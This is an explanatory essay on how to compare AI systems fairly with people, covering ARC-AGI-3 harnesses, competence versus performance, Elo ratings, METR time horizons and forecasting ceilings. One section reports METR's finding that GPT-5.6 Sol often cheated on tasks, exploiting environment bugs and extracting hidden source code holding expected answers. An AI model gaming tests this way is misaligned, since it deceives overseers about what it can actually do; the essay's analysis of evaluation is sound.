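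A language model has absorbed a large amount of medical literature in training, so working without a search engine hinders it much less than it hinders a physician. Each physician also worked alone, whereas the AI system used a program that made the model play several doctors with different roles, who proposed diagnoses and challenged each other.

A fairer test would let physicians consult reference works and colleagues, but not the published cases. Researchers could also use unpublished cases to reduce the risk that the model had seen the answers in training. Nobody knows how much of the 60-point gap would remain. As Margondai and colleagues point out, the cases were also selected for being diagnostically extreme, so 20% is a poor estimate of how often doctors diagnose ordinary patients correctly.

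The restricted test can still tell us what a generalist and a machine can each do from memory.

### Counting moves in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small turn-based games played on a grid of coloured squares. Players receive no rules and have to work out the controls and the goal. To measure how efficiently people and machines learn something new, the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the games, counts the actions they take the first time they play each one.

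In the human tests reported in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), members of the public came to a centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. About ten people tried each game, with one attempt each. Staff prompted them to finish after 20 minutes and stopped them at 30. Participants received $115 to $140 for the session and $5 for every game they solved.

For each level of a game, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. If the number of people is even, the baseline comes from the less efficient of the middle two. A machine's score on the level is

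score = (human actions / machine actions)², up to a maximum of 115%.

A machine that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline therefore scores 25%. Later levels count for more, and no game can contribute more than 100%. The foundation stops a machine once it has used five times the human median number of actions, at which point finishing the level would score only 4%.

The baseline was originally stricter. It came from the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. ARC Prize switched to the median in April 2026 (*ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026). ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that under the earlier baseline, a single lucky choice early in a level could set a standard that later players had little chance of matching.

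The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point at the time, but it could matter far more for a strong model. If the second-best person needs 10 actions on a level, and the median person and a machine each need 15, the machine scores 44% under the old rule and 100% under the new one.

Even under the new rule, most people score well below 100%. ARC Prize's table of results for the 25 public games lists 342 human attempts, of which 145, or 42%, solved the whole game. The baseline leaves out anyone who failed to complete the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48%.

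### Two scores for the same model

A model can't play these games without a harness, which The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes as the software around the model that determines what tools it can use and what it remembers between requests. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that ARC Prize's standard harness discarded its model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see a record of its moves and the brief notes that went with them, but once this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part.

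OpenAI kept the reasoning of its model GPT-5.6 Sol between moves and used "compaction", which summarises a long record instead of cutting off the beginning. With these two settings changed, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize found an even larger difference when it tested GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses on games that ARC Prize keeps off the public site. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

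| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two figures people usually quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but that difference hardly matters, because Astra did far better at its lowest setting with the Provider Adapter than at its highest with the Standard harness. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the 99.9% figure.

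The Provider Adapter score is the better one to compare with the human testers' results, because the testers' thoughts weren't erased between turns and they could remember why they made their last move. ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness gives models from every company the same simple interface, and that a future AGI should be able to cope with it. The shared interface is a good reason to use the harness for ranking models against each other, but it doesn't make the harness a fair match for human memory.

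The Provider Adapter may give the model an advantage, because a model can keep a much more exact record than a person without a notepad. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze game, Astra wrote programs to plan routes and predict the guards' movements. ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers could not run code.

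How the game is presented may also affect performance. People saw a coloured picture, while a model may receive thousands of numbers. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gave one model the opening level of a game in three formats. With the numbers alone, the model used 200 to 300 actions and failed. It finished in 12 to 24 actions with a picture, and in 6 with a picture, a written description and the ability to run code. The human baseline was about 10 actions. This was a single trial on one level, so it shows only that the format can matter.

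The ARC Prize Foundation's paper argues instead that the format was not what held the model back. Its evidence is that a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game without changing the model. On another game, the same model scored 0% with or without the harness. The 97.1% score shows that the model could solve a game in that format with enough help, but it may have needed less help with a picture.

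ARC Prize says that humans and AI "received identical information". Both got the same brief prompt and the same list of possible actions, but they had different incentives to use fewer actions. The human testers earned money by solving games within a 90-minute session and nothing extra for using fewer moves, so it made sense for them to save time by trying something to see what happened. A machine can think for any length of time before each move without reducing its score.

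In its most striking result, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average, when ARC Prize tested it at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter. Astra clearly needed less trial and error than a typical successful tester. But people with plenty of time and a bonus for saving moves might have used considerably fewer actions, which would have narrowed the gap.

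### Competence and performance

Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, what a mind can do in principle, from performance, what it does under the conditions of a test. Someone can perform well without competence or badly despite having it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who passes by cheating and a knowledgeable student who fails because of anxiety. It argues that researchers readily consider both possibilities when they study people, but that when they study language models, they look for shortcuts that could explain a model's success and seldom ask whether a model that failed had the ability.

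The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between humans and machines in 2020. By analogy with research on animals, he argued for "species-fair" comparisons, which remove differences in circumstances that are unrelated to the ability being tested. Without this step, a person or machine that has the ability may fail because of how the test was set up.

Firestone described three ways to make conditions comparable. Researchers can give the machine human limits, for example by blurring its images to match human eyesight. They can put people under the same restrictions that the machine faces in the test. Or they can give each a version of the task suited to how it works.

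Firestone's work with Zhenglong Zhou shows why restricting people's answers can be informative. Some images look like meaningless patterns to people, but image classifiers report a definite object in them. When Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess which label the machine had chosen, people did much better than chance. The classifiers' answers had seemed to show that machines see quite differently from people, but the machine had to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people could say that they saw nothing.

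In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) gave people and machines their own versions of a task. Earlier researchers had cropped photographs to the point where cropping a little more made people's recognition drop sharply. Machines showed no such drop on the same crops, but those crops had been chosen at the limit of human recognition. When Funke and colleagues searched for crops at the machines' own limit, they found a sharp drop there too. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) summarises the work as showing that adapting the conditions to each led to quite different conclusions from those of existing studies.

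Language models can fail for equally irrelevant reasons. A false-belief task tests whether the solver can track what a character wrongly believes, such as where she thinks her keys are after somebody has moved them. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that a model with no training in following instructions may be unable to answer in the required format, yet still give a higher probability to the correct ending of the story. Marking this as a failure would confuse the ability to track beliefs with the ability to follow a format.

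People can misuse this argument to excuse any failure by saying that the model had the competence but the test prevented it from showing it. The claim is worth taking seriously if somebody identifies the limit, removes it and shows that performance improves, as OpenAI did with the discarded reasoning.

Removing the limit must not also supply the ability being tested. The Duke harness let a model solve one game almost perfectly but left it at 0% on another, which suggests that the harness contributed part of the solution to the first. *Just aware enough* (2026) reports Harding and Sharadin's definition, by which a model has a capability if, under suitable conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". One success after many adjustments doesn't meet that standard.

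Whether a limit matters also depends on the claim. Poor memory is irrelevant in a test of eyesight but central in a test of learning. Someone deciding whether to use a machine may care only about how well it performs in practice. A hospital, for example, gains nothing from a system that could diagnose its patients in principle but fails with the hospital's software.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

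A dispute from June 2025 shows how hard it can be to tell competence from performance. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of thought before answering, on four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty could be increased step by step. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involved swapping checkers, ferrying people across a river and rearranging blocks.

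The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size they solved none. Margondai and colleagues quote the paper's phrase for this, "complete accuracy collapse". As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Many readers took the paper as evidence that the models only appeared to reason.

The researcher Alex Lawsen objected that the test had measured how much the models could write. The shortest solution to a Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks need 1,023 moves and fifteen need 32,767. The models had to list every move, and a list for fifteen disks would not fit within their output limit. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that would print the solution, models could write one.

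He also pointed out that some of the river puzzles had no solution. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle is impossible for six or more pairs of travellers, yet the models lost marks for failing to solve it. This objection is correct, so those items should not count against the models.

The objection about length explains only some of the failures. The models could use about 64,000 tokens, or word fragments. At roughly ten tokens per move, the ten-disk solution takes about 10,000 tokens, which should fit, but the models were already failing at around ten disks. One model could solve the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river puzzle that needed only 11. Answer length can't explain that difference. The model may have remembered how to solve the tower puzzle, which is much more common in textbooks and online.

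A model's accuracy can collapse as a puzzle gets longer, even if it is just as accurate on each move. Suppose that it makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time, and that one mistake ruins the solution. It would complete the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, about 97% of the time, and the ten-disk puzzle, which takes 1,023 moves, about 36% of the time. At 99% accuracy per move, it would almost never complete the ten-disk puzzle. Someone who sees only the final scores might wrongly conclude that the model understood the puzzle with five disks but not with ten.

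Lawsen's program tests a different ability, so it does not settle the matter. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model could reproduce the program from memory. Shojaee and colleagues had also given the models the solution procedure, which made little difference. The models apparently had trouble both finding a long procedure and carrying it out reliably. This is a real limit, but a narrower one than being unable to reason.

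People would make mistakes on these puzzles too. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who thought the paper very damaging to language models, acknowledged that many people fail with eight disks. But he argued that we build machines to do what people can't, and that an ordinary computer program solves the puzzle perfectly. That is a good argument if the question is whether to trust a language model with a long calculation, because the model should then be compared with the program, and human failures don't matter.

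Human failures matter if the conclusion is that the models cannot reason, because if failing with ten disks proved that, it would prove the same about most people. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls it a form of "anthropocentric bias" to hold models to standards that humans would not meet either. Anyone who draws the conclusion only about machines has to show that machines fail for a different reason than people do, for example by comparing the kinds of mistakes each makes.

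"The Illusion of Thinking" cannot support a claim that language models were worse than people at the Tower of Hanoi, because Shojaee and colleagues did not test any people. A fair comparison would also need to give people and models similar conditions. A person normally has the disks in front of them and can see the position after each move, while the models had to keep track of it in text. Researchers could show the model an updated board after every move, or ask people to write out all 1,023 moves of the ten-disk puzzle without touching a disk.

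## Choosing a scale for the difference

After a fair test, evaluators still have to choose how to express the difference between the machine and the people. A report might give the share of people the machine beat, the score it would get against the best of them, how long people take to do the tasks it can do, or how few people can do those tasks at all. Some of these scales can no longer measure the difference once a machine has passed every human.

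### Percentiles

A percentile gives only a performer's rank. On the earlier example test, where people average 80 with a standard deviation of 6, moving from the 50th percentile to the 60th takes about 1.5 extra marks, while moving from the 99th to the 99.9th takes about 4.6. A machine that climbs ten percentile points in the middle may therefore have improved less than one that climbs a single point near the top.

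Percentiles also can't distinguish between machines that are better than every human. No human can match the chess program Stockfish 16, from 2023, or its 2026 successor, Stockfish 19, so both sit at the top of any human ranking. But when Pohl (2026), who runs a rating list for chess programs, played them against each other for 3,000 games, Stockfish 16 scored only 36.9%.

### Chess ratings

The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, measures chess players by their results against one another. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

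E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

In the Elo system, a player's expected score is 50% against an equally rated opponent and about 91% against one rated 400 points lower. After a game, each player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between their actual and expected scores. If two players rated 1500 meet and the largest possible change is 20 points, the winner gains 10 points and the loser loses 10.

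According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), human ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. Suppose that a chess program, or engine, has a rating of 3620, a figure once quoted for Stockfish 15. Its lead over Carlsen's peak is 738 points, so

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−738/400)) ≈ 98.6%.

This is an average score, not a chance of winning. An engine that never lost would score 98.6% if it drew about three games in a hundred.

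Carlsen, the best human player, leads a weak club player rated 1000 by 1,882 points, which gives him an expected score of 99.998%. On this scale, his lead is about two and a half times the engine's lead over him.

Comparing odds gives a more dramatic answer. The engine's expected score is about 70 times Carlsen's, while Carlsen's is about 50,000 times that of the player rated 1000, so the second ratio is more than 700 times the first. But these ratios multiply. If Anna outscores Ben ten to one and Ben outscores Carl ten to one, the formula predicts that Anna will outscore Carl a hundred to one. Rating points add (400 + 400 = 800), so they are better for placing players along a line and comparing the gaps.

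Unlike percentiles, ratings can keep rising after engines can beat every human, because engines can play each other. But ratings measure strength only relative to other players, not relative to perfect play.

### Engines that play only engines

The formula works only if both ratings come from the same pool, a set of players connected by games against each other. For this reason, the chess website Lichess warns users that they can't directly compare ratings from different sites. The same problem affects comparisons between engines and people, since the best engines now get their ratings from games against other engines.

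Chessdom's *New record* reports that Stockfish reached 3707 on the Top Chess Engine Championship's rating list by scoring 61% in 260 games, none of them against people. Its opponents were engines with an average rating of 3625. By the rating formula, a score of 61% corresponds to a lead of 78 points over that average, which gives 3703, four points below the published figure.

Results between engines determine only the differences between their ratings. Adding 100 points to every engine's rating leaves all the expected scores the same. CCRL, a group of volunteers who test engines, once took 100 points off all its ratings because they were well above those on other lists (Banks and Hair, *CCRL live lists with 100 Elo reduction*). Hair then asked how people would react if the group gave up any link to human ratings and set the top engine at 0.

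Engine ratings were once linked to human ones. *Real engine ELO* (Pohl and Kominek) describes how the Swedish list SSDF adjusted its early ratings several times to match human ratings. Pohl adds that engine ratings tend to inflate over the years. On his own list he calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks no realistic human-style rating exists for engines this strong. He fixes Stockfish 19 at 3905, which puts Stockfish 18 at 3875. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, both for variants of chess with shuffled starting positions.

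Gaps between engines may also be too wide for the human scale. A contributor to the forum thread *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems* converts engine ratings into those of FIDE, the international chess federation, with a rule of thumb:

FIDE rating = 0.70 × CCRL rating + 840.

Under this rule, an engine rated 3700 by CCRL would rate about 3430 among humans, and its expected score against Carlsen at his peak would be 96% instead of 99%. The contributor wanted more data before extrapolating, so the rule is only a rough guide. Another contributor pointed out that people can choose a style of play that engines handle badly, which no rating conversion accounts for.

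The old rating of 3620 needs updating. The expected score against Carlsen's peak rises from 98.6% to 99.1% with the championship list's 3707, and to 99.7% with Pohl's 3905. The Stockfish project reports that version 19 gained up to 44 points on version 18, but that figure also comes from games between engines. All these numbers support the claim that engines are superhuman at chess, but they leave the size of the lead uncertain by several hundred points.

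### Human time

Most work is not a contest, so it has no wins and losses to calculate a rating from. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's difficulty by how long a person takes to do it. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the first step is to estimate how long a human expert needs for each task. The model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. We can write it as

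chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and k says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the Elo formula in another form. The task takes the place of the opponent, and the logarithm of the human time takes the place of its rating.

Suppose that a model has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and that k is 1. The curve gives it an 89% chance on a one-hour task, 80% on a two-hour task and 20% on a 32-hour task. The same results therefore give an 80% horizon of only two hours.

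The 8 hours in an 8-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people. The model may spend only minutes on each, but it fails half of them, so a professional who reliably finishes such tasks in a day is slower but more dependable. To call the model superhuman, we would still need to know how often people succeed and how good their work is.

### Whose time counts

The human times depend on who does the tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the 2025 METR paper that introduced the method, compared outside contractors with the maintainers of METR's own software on the same jobs. The contractors took about 5 to 18 times as long, because the maintainers already knew the code. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a horizon of 10 hours in contractors' time would be about half an hour to two hours in maintainers' time. The maintainers' time is the better measure for an employer who wants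 to replace experienced staff, while the contractors' time is closer to what a newcomer would need.

METR's time for a task is the average over the people who completed it, or an estimate if nobody did. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested how much this matters. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, as expected, since the average leaves out people who worked for a long time without completing the task. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower a horizon by a factor of 2.3. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that changes all task times by the same proportion shifts every model's horizon together, so it can make the individual figures badly wrong without changing the trend.

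ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks. That would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and could also distort the trend.

The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of how difficult it is for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a model that can do three-minute tasks can do most half-hour ones too. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the time horizon by ten.

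A horizon depends on its set of tasks much as a chess rating depends on its pool of players. When METR (2026) changed its tasks and testing software in January, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, though the models had not changed. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in the statistical model had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. Estimates become more sensitive to such choices as models succeed at nearly all the tasks, because only a few long tasks remain to show where success drops off. METR regards horizons above 16 hours on this set of tasks as unreliable.

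### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR published three very different horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from the same test runs, depending on how it counted the model's attempts to cheat (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software.

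| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The lowest figure is the most defensible measure of what the model achieved within the rules. It may understate what the model could do, since a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task without it. The highest figure treats finding the answer as the same as doing the work, which is wrong for most purposes. But someone assessing the danger of a system that breaks rules might want to know how much it can do by breaking them.

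Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, so it was not a neutral compromise. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

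Longer tasks would help with the shortage of data. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, contains METR's next set of measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added tasks with much longer estimated human times and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Human time is a poor guide to such work, because two people can each spend a week on a design and produce results of very different value.

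Ordinary work has more of this untidiness than most tests do. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter research tasks than the benchmark horizons suggest. If he is right, "a horizon of 11 hours" describes METR's tasks, and an employer can't assume it holds for an 11-hour office job.

### Rarity in the population

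Time is also little help in comparing different abilities. Remembering an obscure fact takes a second if you know it, and no amount of time will help if you don't. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose measuring the difficulty of a question by how few people can answer it. If p is the share of the world's population who would succeed, the level of the question is

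L = −log_B(p).

The base B is the factor by which success becomes rarer with each level. With a base of 10, a question that 10% of humanity could answer is at level 1, one that 1% could answer at level 2, and one that 0.1% could answer at level 3. The scale separates performances near the top that percentiles squeeze together, because the step from the best 10% to the best 1% counts as much as the step from the best 1% to the best 0.1%.

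The levels come from ADeLe, a 2025 framework that rates questions by how much they demand of each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. A language model applies a written rubric to each question and gives every demand a level from 0 to 5 or more. The scale is based on the rough assumption that each extra level makes success ten times rarer, whatever the demand.

Romero and colleagues checked this assumption with questions from five sources that publish human results, including international school tests and a reasoning test from the UK Biobank health study. For each demand, they selected the questions on which no other demand was higher. They then compared the rubric's levels with estimates of how many people in the world would answer correctly. They calculated the base from the slope of a straight line through the averages at each level.

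The bases turned out to be very different. For "volume", roughly the amount of material a question involves, the base was about 32, and for knowledge it was about 5.1. A question that 1% of people can answer is therefore at level

- log(100) / log(10) = 2 with base 10
- log(100) / log(32) ≈ 1.3 for volume
- log(100) / log(5.1) ≈ 2.8 for knowledge.

The rarity is the same in all three cases. Reading the levels without the bases can be badly misleading. A machine that reaches level 3 in both volume and knowledge looks equally good at each, but by the formula about one person in 33,000 reaches that level in volume and about one in 130 in knowledge. After putting the abilities on a common scale, Romero and colleagues found that current models ranked higher relative to people in knowledge than in their other abilities.

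The method doesn't work for some demands. Comprehension and spatial reasoning had bases close to 1, which means that questions with higher ratings were barely harder for people. With a base of 1.1, a question that 1% of people can answer would be at level 48 on a rubric that goes up to about 5. For understanding other people's minds, questions with higher ratings came out as easier, probably because there were too few of them. Romero and colleagues suggest moving some levels and writing harder questions. Until someone does this, the common scale covers only some of the 18 demands.

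### Who estimated humanity's score

No one has given these tests to a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues had language models estimate the results. Each model received a question, the test-takers' success rate and a description of the test-takers. It had to predict the success rate of all of humanity, allowing for differences in age, schooling, health and language.

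They tested the method on cases with a known answer. They gave five language models the success rate of one subgroup, such as the younger participants, and asked for the rate among all participants. The average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR, a free collection of reasoning tests, and 12 to 16 points on TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test for schoolchildren.

These errors mean little without a baseline that uses no language model. On ICAR, assuming that everyone does as well as the subgroup gives an average error of 0.068, so the models did improve on the baseline. On TIMSS, the subgroups' own success rates correlated with the overall rates at about 0.83, while the models' predictions correlated at only about 0.5 to 0.7, so the models' adjustments made the ranking of the questions worse.

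The TIMSS result is more worrying because the test spans many countries, so it is closer to estimating a rate for the whole world. Even there, the problem was made easier because the subgroup was always part of the group whose result the model had to predict. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that language models have Western biases and that the errors grew with cultural distance. Their scale could therefore reflect what is difficult for well-documented populations rather than for humanity as a whole.

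Small errors in the estimated success rate also matter much more for rare abilities. If the true rate is 50% and the estimate is 53%, the level with base 10 barely changes, from 0.30 to 0.28. If the true rate is 1% and the estimate is 4%, the level falls from 2 to 1.4. Claims about superhuman performance depend on rare abilities, for which real data are hardest to get. At level 5, only one person in 100,000 succeeds, so researchers would have to test about a million people to expect ten successes.

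Rarity can also reflect opportunity more than ability. Perhaps 400,000 people can read an Icelandic newspaper, or one in 20,000, which puts the task at about level 4.3 with base 10, even though any teenager in Reykjavik can do it. A translation program that reads Icelandic has a rare skill, but nobody would take this as a sign of exceptional intelligence.

The scale extends further than percentiles, but it also has a limit. With a base of 10, a task that only one of the world's eight billion people can do is at level 9.9. If nobody can do it, p is zero and the formula gives no finite level, whether the machine's lead over the best human is large or small.

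## Checking how far the best humans can be surpassed

A machine that beats every human may be slightly better than the best of them or far better. The largest possible lead depends on the task's headroom, which is the distance between the best human performance and the best possible performance. Noughts and crosses has no headroom because any attentive adult can learn never to lose, so a machine might play it faster than people do but can't play it better.

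For most tasks nobody knows what the best possible performance is, so the headroom has to be estimated.

### Estimating the ceiling

Headroom above the best humans is easiest to measure in a solved game, where the result of perfect play is known. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that draughts (checkers) ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Their program, Chinook, cannot lose. This makes it superhuman, but there was very little room to surpass Marion Tinsley, the greatest human player. He lost only a handful of games in more than forty years, so even a perfect program would have drawn most of its games against him.

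Perfect play in this sense means never throwing away a win or a draw, which doesn't always earn the most points against people who make mistakes. Several moves may be equally perfect, yet only one may set a trap that catches most opponents. A program that chose among perfect moves at random would never lose, but it would win fewer games than one that chose the moves that set traps.

Chess is unsolved except for positions with seven or fewer pieces, for which tables list the best moves. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), the computer scientist Ed Felten estimated the ceiling for the full game from error rates. He considered a player who makes a mistake on 1% of moves in games lasting 50 moves, and rounded the share of flawless games to half. The player gets an even result against a perfect opponent in those games, and so scores at least 25% overall even after losing all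 the others. Under the Elo formula, that score puts the player 191 points below the opponent. (The chance of 50 correct moves in a row is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, which would cut the gap to about 145 points.) A player with a low error rate must therefore be close to the highest rating anyone could reach.

Felten reported that research by Ken Regan estimated this highest rating at about 3600. The best engines were then rated 3400 to 3500 and gaining about 50 points a year, so Felten expected progress to level off within a few years. Engine lists now show ratings well above 3600, but those ratings have drifted away from the human scale, so they can't by themselves prove Regan's estimate wrong.

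Pohl's match between two versions of Stockfish is better evidence. A perfect player would score at least 50% in a long match in which each side plays every opening once as White and once as Black, as is normal in engine testing. Stockfish 16 scored 36.9% against Stockfish 19, so it is at least 93 Elo points short of perfection.

The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how much room there is above the best human. If perfect play is rated 3600, Magnus Carlsen at his peak of 2882 would score about 1.6% against it. Each flawless game earns at least half a point, so no more than about 3% of his games could be flawless. With 50 moves a game, that means he would turn a win into a draw or a draw into a loss at least once every 15 moves or so. This applies the Elo formula to a rating gap that almost no real games have tested, but it suggests that the best human can be surpassed by a wide margin.

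Some positions are lost no matter how skilled the player is. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* describes a superintelligence that starts a game of chess with only its king and pawns, and points out that an unpractised human with a full set of pieces would beat it easily.

Forecasting has a different kind of ceiling, because some events are partly a matter of chance. Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. If the event's real probability is p, the expected score is

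p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The second term is the forecaster's own error, which is zero for a perfect forecaster. No forecaster can reduce the first term, so for an event with a 70% chance of happening, nobody can expect to score better than 0.21.

This floor depends on what the forecaster can know. Weather forecasts have gained roughly a day of useful range per decade because better measurements and faster computers let forecasters predict what they once had to treat as chance. So "noise that no forecaster can predict" means noise that nobody can predict from the information available now.

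### The case that people are already near the limit

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that machines will rarely surpass people as completely as they have in chess. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can do far more because they have better tools, more knowledge and institutions that let them work together. On this view, biology does not set the limit of human ability, and comparing a machine with an unaided person leaves out most of what makes people capable.

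Narayanan and Kapoor also think that many important tasks leave little room to improve on human performance, because most of the remaining error is unavoidable. For example, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people "to act against their own self-interest".

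Chess differs from these tasks in a way that favours machines. As Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* notes, a chess program can look many moves ahead because the rules are fixed and both players see the whole board. A diplomat or a campaign manager has neither advantage. This rules out looking far ahead as a way to surpass humans at these tasks, but a machine could still do so by reading more or by making fewer errors with the same information.

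The argument about tools needs a limit on which tools count. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. If people may use the machine they are competing with, they can always copy its answer and tie, so the machine could win only when they overruled its good advice. Narayanan and Kapoor make their two predictions testable by restricting the humans to "simple automated tools".

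### Forecasting against trained teams

ForecastBench, a test that keeps adding questions about events whose outcomes are still unknown, compares models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, report its results from the summer of 2024:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
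|---|---|
| Superforecasters, combined | 0.096 |
| General public, median forecast | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 0.133 |

Both human scores combine many people's forecasts, which cancels out some individual mistakes, so the best model was probably already better than a typical member of the public, but it was clearly behind the superforecasters. If the superforecasters had known the real probability of every event, the model's extra 0.026 would mean its forecasts were typically off by about 16 percentage points, since √0.026 ≈ 0.16.

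We can't tell from the superforecasters' score of 0.096 how much better a forecaster could have done. If every event had an 11% or an 89% chance, 0.096 would be about as good as anyone could do. If the chances were all 5% or 95%, a perfect forecaster would score 0.0475, and about half of the superforecasters' error would have been avoidable. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so the claim that people are close to the limit is a guess until a forecaster does clearly better on the same questions.

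The models have since improved. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, published scores adjusted for question difficulty: 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model. A linear extrapolation of the models' results had them matching the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. But a linear extrapolation doesn't account for a floor on the scores. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the models' progress to flatten at about the superforecasters' level, as it should if people are already near the limit.

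Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests closer to the one in the prediction. According to Lee and colleagues, it combines the best AI systems from earlier rounds into a single forecaster and has it compete against a group of about ten experts on roughly 100 questions. The experts stayed ahead through the first half of 2025, although newer models consistently did much better than older ones.

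These contests test the right people, since the prediction is about trained humans and teams, but the questions fit less well. ForecastBench mixes politics with topics such as share prices and the weather, so a model could lead overall because of those topics while only matching people on elections. A tie would not refute the prediction, which is only that AI will not "meaningfully" outperform people. The published scores up to late 2025 are consistent with it, but newer models are much better than the ones tested.

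Anyone who claims that a model has surpassed the superforecasters should also show that it couldn't have seen the answers. Lee and colleagues describe early studies that asked about events from before the model's training data ended, or let the model search the web and find articles written after the event. Such leaks can let a model score better than the noise floor allows. Other studies had too few questions to support their claims.

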